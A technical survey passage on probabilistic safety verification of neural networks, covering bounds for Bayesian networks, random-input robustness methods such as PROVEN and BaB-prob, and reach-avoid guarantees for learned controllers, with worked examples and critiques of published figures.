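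It does hold for softmax confidences, which are never negative. If S requires a confidence of at least c in one class, the mean confidence in that class is at least c · P_safe throughout T, and the decision is safe if this product exceeds ½. For example, c = 0.9 and P_safe = 0.6 give 0.54. If S requires only that each sampled network gives the class the higher confidence in a two-class problem, c is barely ½, and no P_safe below 1 is enough for the product to exceed ½.

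### Bounds on the averaged prediction

To prove decision robustness for a classifier, one needs bounds on each class's mean confidence that hold for all inputs in T. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the decision cannot change. Wicker and colleagues obtain such bounds by choosing boxes J₁, J₂, … in weight space that do not overlap. For each box they compute a lower limit m_i on the confidence over all weights in the box and all inputs in T. The mean confidence is then at least

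Σ_i P(J_i) · m_i,

where the weights outside the boxes count as if their confidence were 0. For the upper bound they count as 1. If the boxes contain 90% of the probability and the confidence inside them is at least 0.7, the mean is at least 0.63. In regression there is no worst possible output to assign to the uncovered weights, so a Gaussian posterior needs some other way to limit their contribution.

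For a handwritten-digit classifier with 128 hidden units, they report that the average lower bound for the correct class over 1,000 test images stays above ½ for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On pictures of clothing, which show no digit, they report that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel can raise the confidence in any class above 40%. For a network that distinguishes two types of traffic signs, they report certified correct decisions for 53.8% of 250 images and certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise. This network classified only about 72% of its test images correctly. Ordinary training reached 98%, but the method could not certify any images for the resulting network. The noise result is weak evidence of good calibration, because a network that is unsure about everything would also pass.

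These numbers have a more serious problem. For the digits, the paper describes a posterior with independent normal weights and five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sampled weight vector. Such a box contains at most 98.8% of each weight's distribution. The network has 101,770 weights and biases, so the five boxes together contain less than 10^−500 of the joint probability, and the formula gives a lower bound of practically 0. The reported bounds cannot follow from the formula unless the standard deviations used for the boxes are much larger than the posterior's own. They may describe the networks inside the boxes, but they are not certified bounds for the whole posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids the problem because its posterior is a finite list of weight vectors, and the boxes can shrink to those vectors.

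Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the average without dividing up weight space. Let z₁, …, z_K be the values that leave each layer, and let c(z_K) be the quantity whose mean should stay small, such as a wrong class's confidence minus that of the correct class. (Their printed condition for correct classification has the two classes the wrong way round.) For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K,

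E[c(z_K)] = E[λ₁(z₁)] + Σ_k E[λ_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) − λ_k(z_k)] + E[c(z_K) − λ_K(z_K)],

where k runs from 1 to K − 1, because all the added terms cancel. One can now replace each term by its largest possible value, one layer at a time, and the sum is an upper bound whatever the functions are. An optimiser then adjusts the functions to make it as low as possible.

The best choice is λ_K = c and λ_k(z) = E[λ_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) | z_k = z], which makes the bound exact. Adams and colleagues use the same backward recursion in BNN-DP. Computing these functions exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Berrada and colleagues use only linear functions for stochastic networks.

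The small example that explains the method contains an error. It bounds the mean of e^(−X), where X is a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, restricted to values between 0 and 1. The example gives an upper bound of 0.37, but the true mean is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The calculation uses the mean of X before the restriction (1) instead of the mean after it (0.54). With the correct mean, the same linear function gives a valid bound of 0.66. The error does not affect the theorem.

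On digit classifiers that Wicker and colleagues had trained for their 2020 paper, the method certified the averaged decision for more test images than plain linear bound propagation did:

| Hidden layers and units per layer | Change per pixel | Linear bounds | Berrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
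| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

The improvement added about 520 seconds to a running time of 17 seconds. They also tested whether low confidence reliably identifies images from outside the training classes, even after an attacker has altered them. They measured the probability that such an image gets a lower confidence than an ordinary one, which would be 50% by guessing. For large image classifiers with dropout, earlier bounds guaranteed 0%, and the new ones guarantee between 25% and 30%. Actual attacks reduced the probability only to between 61% and 67%, so the true worst-case value lies between the guarantees and these results.

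These guarantees require every layer's output to be bounded, but Gaussian weights make the outputs unbounded. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. Adams and colleagues object that, for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, this keeps only 0.1% of the posterior. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 2,545 weights and biases, each with a 99.73% chance of falling within the cutoff, and 0.9973^2545 is about 0.001, which confirms their figure. The bounds are therefore proved for the truncated network rather than the original. The two networks' predictions may still be very similar, since the cut reduces each weight's variance by less than 3%, but nobody has proved how similar they are.

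BNN-DP covers the whole Gaussian posterior. Adams and colleagues call a network robust at x* if its decision changes by at most γ anywhere in T, and they compute a range for the mean output over T. For a noisy sine surface and a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, the range was 0.039 wide, compared with 2.5 for the method of Berrada and colleagues with weights cut off at three standard deviations. BNN-DP gives a narrower range because it averages over the weights of each layer, while the other method allows for the worst combination of weights. With three hidden layers of 256 units, the widths were 14.2 and 2,882. The BNN-DP range is still far narrower, but a width of 14.2 is almost uninformative for a function that varies roughly between −1 and 1.

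For digit classifiers, BNN-DP certified larger changes per pixel than its competitor: 0.0150 compared with 0.0102 for one hidden layer of 64 units, and 0.0032 compared with 0.0016 for three. On convolutional networks, Berrada and colleagues' method certified slightly larger changes, though only for the truncated posterior.

For Gaussian processes, the averaged prediction has a closed form and is closely related to the pointwise probabilities. A normal variable is below its mean half the time, so if S allows all outputs up to some limit t, the mean prediction at x is at most t exactly when the pointwise safety probability there is at least ½. Decision robustness then holds if and only if the lowest pointwise value is at least ½, and a P_safe above ½ is sufficient. The same holds for two classes with the usual sigmoid confidence, because the mean confidence exceeds ½ exactly when the mean score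 is positive. A Bayesian network of ordinary size has no such guarantee because its outputs are generally not normally distributed, and the example with classes A and B shows how the relation fails.

The mean also appears in the upper bound that Cardelli and colleagues derived in 2018 for the probability that the output at some point in T falls more than δ below the output at x*. They first compute the largest change of the mean over T and then an upper limit on the expected size of the largest random fluctuation around it. If these two add up to less than δ, the probability is at most e^(−η²/(2ξ)), where η is δ minus their sum and ξ is the largest variance of the difference between the two outputs. A check of decision robustness would need only the first of these quantities, the change of the mean.

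### Does P_safe matter if the system averages?

Berrada and colleagues argue that P_safe is stricter than necessary. They reason that Bayesian networks average over their weights in practice, so requiring P(f^w(x) ∈ S) ≥ p_min at each input separately should be enough. Adams and colleagues likewise write that the 2020 definition is "not directly related to adversarial attacks on the BNN decision".

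This objection is right for a classifier that uses the averaged confidences. The tent network is harmless once its outputs are averaged, although its P_safe is zero. But the condition that Berrada and colleagues propose in this argument describes a single draw against an attacker who chose the input beforehand, not the average. In the example with classes A and B, the condition holds for p_min = 0.6 and class A, but the averaged decision is B. Their experiments do use the right quantity, the mean confidence.

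Real systems also cannot average over infinitely many networks. They draw a finite number n and average those, which gives another random function. P_safe applies to this function without any change to the definition, if we treat the n weight vectors as one long vector. For the V-shaped network, averaging n outputs is the same as averaging the weights, whose standard deviation falls to 0.5/√n:

| Networks averaged | P_safe of the average |
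|---|---|
| 1 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.998 |
| all | 1 |

P_safe for a single draw and decision robustness are the two ends of this scale. A result proved for the exact mean is a good approximation for the average of n draws if n is large and the mean stays well inside S, but a deployed average of ten or twenty draws still has some probability of being unsafe. Someone certifying the system as built should use P_safe for the average it actually computes.

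In other uses, averaging would be a mistake. Wicker and colleagues suggest P_safe for reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment. The posterior then expresses uncertainty about how the world behaves, although the world behaves in only one way. Suppose a network predicts where a car will be after braking on a wet road. Half of the draws predict that it drifts two metres to the left, and the other half that it drifts two metres to the right. The lane allows one metre on either side. The averaged prediction puts the car safely in the middle, where no draw puts it. The driver needs P_safe, which is 0 because every draw puts the car outside the lane.

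## Random inputs instead of random weights

P_safe puts a probability distribution on the weights and none on the inputs. Another specification does the reverse: the network is fixed, the input is random, and the question is how likely the output is to be safe. Papers on this version also use the names "probabilistic verification", "probabilistic robustness" and "safe probability", so the name alone does not tell a reader which quantity is meant. For a fixed network f and a distribution p over inputs, write

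P_in = P( f(x) ∈ S ) for x drawn from p.

The probability that a random input produces a safe output is the integral of p(x) over all inputs with safe outputs, while P_safe is the integral of p(w | D) over the safe weight set H. We can check whether a sampled input has a safe output by running the network once, but checking whether a sampled weight vector is in H requires a proof that the network is safe for every input in T.

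A fixed network can have a P_in of 0.999 and still be unsafe. For example, with weights 1.503 and 1, the V-shaped network exceeds an output limit of 1.5 only when x is above 0.998. If x is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], this happens with probability 0.001. The network still fails the deterministic specification, because the input 1 gives 1.503.

If the weights are random as before and x is drawn independently of them, the output is safe with probability 0.978, compared with a P_safe of 0.708. P_safe is lower because a draw of the weights counts as a failure if any input gives an unsafe output. For example, a draw with w₁ = 2 and a safe left arm counts as a failure even though it is unsafe only for x above 0.75, an eighth of all inputs.

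For a fixed network, the two specifications are equivalent only if the required probability is 1. If T is a box, p has positive density throughout it, f is continuous and S is closed, then any unsafe input has unsafe neighbours with positive total probability. P_in therefore equals 1 exactly when the network is safe on all of T. If P_in is 0.999999, some input is unsafe, but no finite number of random tests is guaranteed to distinguish that value from 1.

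### Estimating rare failures by sampling

As with random weights, counting failures among random draws is slow when failures are rare. At a probability of 3 × 10^−13, it takes about three trillion draws on average to see one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reach such events in stages. They describe failure by a number s(x), for instance the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that x is a failure when s(x) ≥ 0. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, works as follows:

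1. Draw N inputs from p and compute s for each.
2. Choose a level L that a fixed fraction of them reach, say one tenth.
3. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the inputs that reached L.
4. Move every copy by a random walk that follows p but never falls below L, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat with a higher level until L reaches 0, then multiply the fractions.

A probability of 3 × 10^−13 is the product of twelve factors of 0.1 and one factor of 0.3. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps of the walk between levels, estimating it takes about 1.2 million runs of the network.

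If the network has no failures, the levels never reach 0, so the algorithm stops and returns zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. A failure found along the way proves that the network is unsafe. A returned zero does not prove that it is safe, because the product is only an estimate and the samples may have gathered around inputs that are almost unsafe, missing a small unsafe region elsewhere. Webb and colleagues report that the method gave the same verdicts as formal verifiers on benchmark problems and scaled to larger networks. They also argue that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict when failures cannot be eliminated. A classifier of objects in a car's path will almost certainly make some mistakes, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it.

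Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, give a guarantee with a stated confidence. They measure safety by a number a·y + b, which is negative for unsafe outputs. Their probabilistic robustness level is the largest r that this number reaches with probability at least 1 − ε, and with ε = 0 it becomes the worst case. To bound it, they draw N inputs, fit a simple set such as an ellipsoid around the N outputs, and take the lowest safety value in that set. If q parameters describe the set and the fitting problem is convex,

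N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + q)

draws are enough. With confidence 1 − δ, the set then contains the output of a new random input with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10^−5 and q = 3, this takes 291 draws, whatever the size of the network. For ε = 10^−6 it takes 29 million.

The choice of set should take safety into account. In one example, the network applies ReLU to each of two inputs, and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. ReLU is never negative, so every output is safe. But the smallest circle around the sampled outputs extends below −0.5, so it can't be used to certify the network. A circle chosen to keep its lowest safety value high can. If the sets are half-spaces and their size doesn't matter, the method reduces to Anderson and Sojoudi's earlier certification procedure for random input noise.

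### Bounds from the distribution of the noise

*PROVEN* (2018), by Weng, Chen and colleagues, avoids sampling by combining linear bounds on the network with the known distribution of the noise. Take the small network from the opening section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs independent and uniform on [1, 3], and require y ≥ 2.5. The smallest output is 2, so the deterministic specification fails. The linear bounds

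x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1 ≤ y ≤ x₁ + x₂

hold throughout the box. The lower one is at least 2.5 with probability 0.667 and the upper one with probability 0.969, so P_in lies between these values.

*PROVEN* covers zero-mean Gaussian noise and independent bounded noise, and its bound has a closed form. On image classifiers, it certified perturbations up to 78.9% larger than a worst-case analysis could for small networks, and up to 32.8% larger for large ones. These figures are for a "confidence level" of 99.99%, which here means the probability over the noise, so one noise draw in ten thousand may still change the class even though the bound itself is certified.

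Sometimes an engineer knows only the mean and covariance of the noise. For this case, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) study two problems. The first is to bound the probability of an unsafe output. The second is to take a confidence ellipsoid, which contains the random input with a stated probability, and find an ellipsoid that contains the output with at least that probability. Knowing less about the noise makes the input ellipsoid larger. In two dimensions, Chebyshev's inequality gives an ellipsoid that contains at least 95% of any distribution with the given mean and covariance, but its axes are about 2.6 times as long as those a Gaussian would need.

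To carry such information through the network, they replace each activation function with linear and quadratic constraints. For y = ReLU(z), these can be y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) found in *BaB-prob* that this method ran out of memory or time on everything except toy networks. On those, it proved none of the 49 instances in which the property held. Their table lists these as "false" answers, but they write that the method never called a true property false. Its bounds were probably too weak to prove the property.

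### Branch and bound

Linear bounds leave a gap when a ReLU unit could be either active or inactive. *BaB-prob* closes the gap by splitting on such units. Given a required probability η, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds on the output and turn them into a lower and an upper bound on P_in.
2. If the lower bound is at least η, answer "true". If the upper bound is below η, answer "false".
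3. Otherwise take the branch with the largest gap, pick an undecided unit in it, and make one new branch where the unit's input is negative and one where it is not.
4. Recompute the bounds in both new branches, where this unit is now linear. Add up the probabilities over all branches and return to step 2.

In the example with η = 0.8, the initial range for P_in, from 0.667 to 0.969, contains η, so it is inconclusive. Splitting on the only undecided unit gives the two cases from the opening section. The branch where y = 2x₂ contributes a probability of 0.383, and the branch where y = x₁ + x₂ contributes 0.484. Their sum, 0.867, is the exact P_in. This is greater than η, so the answer is "true".

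Wang and Tsiotras prove that the algorithm is sound and complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it answers "true" if and only if the property holds. Once every unit in a branch is decided, the branch's two bounds coincide. As in deterministic verification, the number of branches can grow exponentially, so it matters which unit is split next. One version of the algorithm splits units layer by layer, because the input of a first-layer unit is an exact linear function of the network's input, so the split introduces no further error. The other uses a heuristic from deterministic verification that estimates how much each split will improve the bound.

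Boetius, Leue and Sutter also use branch and bound but split the input region instead. In the example, interval bounds on the four quarters of the box prove half of it safe and leave the rest undecided, so P_in lies between 0.5 and 1. Sixteen boxes raise the lower limit to 0.75. Part of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs runs diagonally, so the limits computed from boxes can approach 0.867 but never reach it.

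Wang and Tsiotras compared these methods with their own implementation of *PROVEN*, whose code is not public. The task was to decide within 120 seconds whether P_in was at least 0.95 under small Gaussian noise. The percentages are the shares of instances decided:

| Benchmark | Inputs | *PROVEN* | Input splitting | *BaB-prob*, by layer | *BaB-prob*, heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
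| Text classification | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

Splitting on units works better than splitting the input when the network has many inputs, and worse when it has few. The largest networks here are small by current standards, and the better version of *BaB-prob* left two thirds of the cases in the last row undecided.

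The experiments also give a weaker guarantee than the theorem. Computing the branch probabilities exactly took too long in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by sampling. Their results therefore hold only with statistical confidence, which was above 99.99% on nearly all problems. The method also needs bounded inputs, so in the toy experiments they truncated the Gaussian to a ball containing 99.7% of its probability. A certified probability of 0.95 under the truncated noise guarantees only about 0.947 under the original noise.

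Li and colleagues return to splitting the input, but they choose better cuts and fully certify their bounds. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it, and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the edge of S. It then divides the box with a regression tree, which looks for the cuts that best separate high values from low ones. A deterministic verifier checks each piece. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on P_in, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. These bounds hold even if unlucky samples lead to poor cuts.

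For one collision-avoidance network, this gave a range from 0.985 to 1 in 47 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, took 316 seconds and gave a range from 0.934 to 0.997. For another network the range was 0.924 to 0.992, which proves that at least 0.8% of the input probability is unsafe. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the ranges were 0.08 to 0.65 wide, so some are too wide to be very informative. Li and colleagues prove that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any tolerance ε. But in the experiments they stopped once the probability of each box was below ε, and many small boxes can add up to a wide range.

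They also report that basic input splitting, their stand-in for the method of Boetius and colleagues, failed to finish within two hours on any of nine collision-avoidance networks. This is consistent with the 92.5% in the table, because deciding whether P_in exceeds 0.95 is much easier than narrowing down its value until every undecided box is tiny.

Knowing where the safe inputs are can also be useful, for instance to retrain the network on the rest. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues list safe boxes, a task at least as hard as counting unsafe inputs. They test random samples instead of using a verifier. If n random inputs from a box are all safe, then at least a fraction R of the box is safe with confidence 1 − R^n. With n = 3,500 and R = 0.995, this holds simultaneously for up to 10,000 boxes with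 99.9% confidence. For a network with two inputs, the method found 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%.

Each listed box may contain up to 0.5% unsafe inputs, so the boxes are not safe regions in the deterministic sense. Marzari and colleagues also prove that the boxes cover most of the safe area, but only if R > 1 − ε^d, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the smallest side of a box as a fraction of the region's side. The theorem is informative only for safe regions at least 3ε wide, so ε can be at most one third. With five inputs, R would have to exceed 0.9958. Their collision-avoidance results use R = 0.995, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to them, although the safety guarantee does.

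### Whether unlikely failures should count

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that failures at very unlikely inputs may be acceptable when nobody is trying to cause them. Requiring safety at every input near a test point is then too strong. It is also too weak, they add, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test points. They propose a condition on pairs of inputs drawn from the real-world distribution D:

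P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Two nearby inputs should usually have nearby outputs. One suggested way to check this is to enclose all violating pairs in a set of polyhedra and sample within those, but the paper that proposes this reports no experiments.

Drawing both inputs from D can give rare inputs less weight among close pairs than they have in D, which weakens the case for this specification. Suppose 90% of inputs are daytime images and 10% are night images, two daytime images are as likely to be close as two night images, and a daytime image is never close to a night image. The ratio of daytime pairs to night pairs among close pairs is then 0.81 to 0.01, so only about 1.2% are night pairs. A network that fails on all of these night pairs and no others would pass with ε = 0.02.

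Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, add that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This is a good reason not to expect perfection, but the remaining failures may still be harmful.

The objection is that an attacker chooses the input, so its probability under D doesn't matter, even if adversarial examples fill only a negligible part of the input space. A linear classifier shows how much random and chosen changes can differ in effect. Let the score be a sum of 784 pixels with weights 1 or −1, let noise change each pixel independently by up to c, and suppose the class changes when the score falls by 162c. Random changes mostly cancel, so the probability of such a fall is below one in ten million by Hoeffding's inequality. An attacker who knows the signs of the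 weights can cause the same fall by moving each pixel about a fifth of c in the right direction.

Mangal and colleagues concede that worst-case robustness may make sense under certain threat models, so much of the disagreement is about which inputs a given system will receive. Their argument applies to a collision-avoidance network whose inputs vary because of sensor noise, provided that D describes the noise well even in rare conditions. How high P_in must be then depends on how many inputs the system receives. The argument does not apply to spam filters, malware detectors or face recognition at a border, because people gain by fooling them. It can also fail without an attacker, for example when a planner searches a learned model for the action with the best predicted outcome. Such a search tends to find inputs for which the model overestimates the outcome, however rare they are under D.

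Many systems face both kinds of input. Someone photographs a traffic sign that nobody selected, and someone else has put a sticker on it. For that case, one can draw the test point x* from D and require safety throughout a region T(x*) around it:

P( f(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T(x*) ) for x* drawn from D.

The share of test images that a verifier certifies is an estimate of a lower bound on this probability.

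### Random inputs and random weights together

When both are random, let r(w) be the probability that f^w gives a safe output for an input drawn from p. The simplest specification sets a minimum for the average of r(w) over the weights, which is the joint probability that a random network is safe at a random input. For the V-shaped network this is the 0.978 from above. A stricter specification limits how many networks may be bad:

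P( r(w) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − η,

where the outer probability is over the weights. Here ε is the share of inputs on which a network may fail, and η is the acceptable probability of drawing a network that fails on more than that. For the V-shaped network with uniform inputs:

| Largest allowed share of unsafe inputs, ε | Probability of drawing a network within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.708 |
| 0.05 | 0.824 |
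| 0.10 | 0.916 |

The stricter form connects the two specifications because its probability equals P_safe when ε = 0. The joint probability alone gives only a bound. By Markov's inequality, an average failure rate of 0.022 means at most 22% of networks can fail on more than a tenth of their inputs, while the actual share is 8.4%.

Two systems with the same joint probability can behave differently. In the tent network, every draw fails on about 1% of inputs. Another network might be safe everywhere in 99% of draws and unsafe everywhere in the remaining 1%. The joint probability is about 0.99 for both, but P_safe is 0 for the tent and 0.99 for the other. If every car in a fleet carries its own draw, all the cars using the tent network fail occasionally, while one in a hundred using the other network has a controller that never works. A road test would soon expose the cars with broken controllers,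 but it could easily miss a tent's narrow unsafe region.

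## Networks used step by step in a control loop

In a control loop, a network's output influences its own next input. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. Lechner and colleagues use one as the controller that chooses the action. Both specifications concern the whole trajectory, so both are indexed by time, as they were for the heated rooms, but the random transitions now come from a network.

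### The transition kernel of a Bayesian model

Let x_k be the state at step k and u_k the action. The model of Wicker and colleagues is

x_k = f^w(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}) + v_k,

where v_k is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For a fixed weight vector, the next state is normally distributed around the network's prediction. Averaging over the posterior gives the transition kernel

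T(X | x, u) = ∫ P( f^w(x, u) + v ∈ X ) p(w | D) dw.

The reach-avoid probability P_reach is again the probability that the state enters a goal set within N steps and stays in the safe set A until then. The kernel describes only one step, so to find P_reach we also need to know whether successive steps use the same weights.

### One draw for the whole run, or a new draw at every step

Suppose there is no noise and a drawn network maps every safe state back into A with probability 0.9, so P_safe(A, A) = 0.9. Each step is then like one of the repeated queries discussed earlier. If the system uses the same drawn network throughout, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.9 over any horizon. If it draws a new network at every step, the guaranteed probability over ten steps falls to 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. The true probability equals this value if every network that fails to map all safe states back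 into A sends all of them outside A.

Redrawing can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a current of unknown direction carries a boat one metre per step. The model is x_{k+1} = x_k + w, where w is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The boat starts at 0 and must stay in the range from −3 to 3. If w is drawn once and kept, the boat drifts in one direction and leaves the range at the fourth step, so its probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0. If w is redrawn at every step, the movements partly cancel and the probability is 0.547.

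The real current flows in one direction, so a single draw describes it correctly. Redrawing suits influences that change from step to step, such as gusts of wind.

Redrawing is mathematically convenient because it makes the state a Markov process. Suppose the boat may start at 1 or 3 and is now at 2. With a single draw, a boat that came from 1 will continue to 3, and one that came from 3 will continue to 1, because w is fixed and can be inferred from where the boat came from. With redrawing, the boat moves to 1 or 3 with probability ½ each, regardless of its past. Under a single draw, only the pair (x, w) is a Markov process, and w never changes.

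If the weights are drawn once and kept for the whole run, we can run the backward recursion separately for each weight vector and then average the resulting probabilities over the posterior. If they are redrawn at every step, we average the transition kernels first and run the recursion once. Choosing a policy is harder with a single draw, because the best controller may need to remember earlier steps. For example, a boat's pilot can learn from the first step which way the current flows and then steer against it.

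Wicker and colleagues redraw the weights at every step, which they describe as common in the literature. Lechner and colleagues' controller draws weights whenever it chooses an action, but their proof also covers a single draw. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) fixes the controller's weights and redraws only the noise.

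### A lower bound for every cell of the state space

The reach-avoid recursion has no closed form for a Bayesian network's kernel. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the state space into cells and compute a number L_k(q) for each cell q and step k. This number never exceeds the probability of reaching the goal safely from any state in q in the remaining steps. At the last step it is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for all others. The algorithm then works backwards:

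1. Choose a value v, the highest bound at step k + 1 among the cells near q.
2. Sample weight vectors from the posterior and put a small box around each.
3. For each weight box, compute a box of next states that covers every state in q, every weight vector in the weight box, and all noise up to ±ε in each coordinate.
4. Keep the weight box if every cell that the next states can touch has a bound of at least v.
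5. Set L_k(q) = v · η^n · P(kept boxes), where n is the number of state coordinates and η is the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays within ±ε.

Each step is thus a P_safe calculation, with q as the input region and the cells with good bounds as the safe set.

Smaller cells can give tighter bounds. Suppose the goal is the interval [0, 1], and a drawn network moves the state left by 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. With one step left, every state between 1 and 1.8 reaches the goal with probability 0.9. But the cell [1, 2] moves to [0.2, 1.2], which is partly outside the goal, so its bound is 0. If we cut the cell into quarters, three get the correct bound of 0.9. Smaller cells require more computation, because their number again grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

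To find a good policy, the algorithm tries 100 actions for each cell and step. It estimates the average next bound for each action from 250 sampled networks and keeps the best action. This estimate can select an action, but a guarantee still requires the certified calculation. For larger action spaces, Wicker and colleagues train one small network per time step to steer towards cells with high bounds and away from cells with low ones. (Their printed loss function has both signs reversed, so minimising it would do the opposite.)

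In the benchmark, a puck must slide around obstacles to a goal. Its state has two position and two velocity coordinates, and the Bayesian model has 50 hidden units. In the table, "learned" policies come from ordinary reinforcement learning with the model, and "synthesised" policies maximise the bound.

| Obstacle layout | Policy | Successful simulations | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above 0 |
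|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| v1 | synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| v2 | learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| v2 | synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of three to four. Wicker and colleagues claim a factor of eight to nine in their introduction, but these results do not support that. Certifying a policy over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and synthesis took eight.

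However, the bounds do not fit the formula. With the stated η = 0.99 and four coordinates, the noise factor is 0.99^4 = 0.961 per step, so no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. Under the synthesised policy for v1, the certified cells average 0.789 / 0.808 = 0.976. For the average to be that high, goal cells, whose bound is 1, must make up at least 30% of the state space. Goal cells have this bound under every policy, so the learned policy's average should also be at least 0.3, but it is 0.212. The program may have left out the noise factor, as the printed synthesis algorithm does. With the factor included and η = 0.99, a cell 50 steps from the goal could not have a bound above 0.134. If the noise is small, the factor can be included without weakening the bounds much by raising η to 0.9999, which widens the noise range from 2.58σ to 3.89σ and brings the factor to 0.9996 per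 step.

A higher bound can also come from an overconfident model. On layout v1, the learned policy had an average bound of 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to the variational posterior, which showed only a fifth to a tenth as much uncertainty as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior. After synthesis, the average bounds were close, at 0.762 and 0.789 respectively.

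Deeper models gave lower bounds: 0.811 with one hidden layer of 12 units, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Sampling more networks raised the last figure to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long, so the drop came mostly from limited verification effort rather than the deeper model. In up to 48 dimensions, where a full grid is impossible, the certificates covered only single steps towards a goal that moves ahead of the puck. The bound at 48 dimensions was about 0.5, so the guarantee for ten such steps in a row would be 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

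### An invariant set for a Bayesian controller

Lechner and colleagues assume that the system's dynamics are known and deterministic, and that only the controller is random. They want every trajectory to stay safe over an unlimited horizon. A controller that draws new Gaussian weights at every step will usually fail eventually, so they again reject all draws outside a box around the mean weights and prove safety for the rest.

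The proof uses a safe positive invariant, a set of states with these properties:

- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, any weight vector in the box leads to a next state in the set.

A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it. The last condition covers every allowed weight vector at every step, so the proof holds whether the controller keeps one sampled weight vector or draws new ones.

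For example, let x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k and let the controller choose u_k = −w·x_k, where w is normal with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.25. The state must stay between −1 and 1. The next state is (1.2 − w)·x_k, so a weight keeps this interval invariant if it lies between 0.2 and 2.2. A box of two standard deviations around the mean runs from 0.2 to 1.2, so every weight in it keeps the interval invariant. A single draw does so with probability 0.977. Rejecting draws outside the box raises the probability to 1, but it also discards the harmless weights between 1.2 and 2.2, because the box has to be symmetric around the mean.

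In realistic systems, nobody knows the invariant in advance, so a second, deterministic network learns it. This network scores each state, and the candidate set contains all states that score at least zero. A constraint solver then searches for a violation of any of the three conditions. If it finds one, such as a state in the set whose successor lies outside, the algorithm adds it to the training data and continues the search. Once the solver proves there is none, the algorithm tries a larger box. The printed algorithm returns "unsafe" if it runs out of time, but failing to find an invariant does not prove that the system is unsafe.

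Lechner and colleagues tested three systems with piecewise linear dynamics. Each had one controller with random weights in all layers and another with fixed weights in the first layer. The table gives the half-width of the largest box they verified, in standard deviations σ of the weights.

| System | First layer fixed | All layers random |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ (760 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
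| Inverted pendulum | 2σ (40 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ (154 s) | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Without retraining on violations, only one of the six searches succeeded, the one for a box of 0.2σ. The best results also needed extra training states, which the algorithm labels as safe or unsafe by simulating the system from each one.

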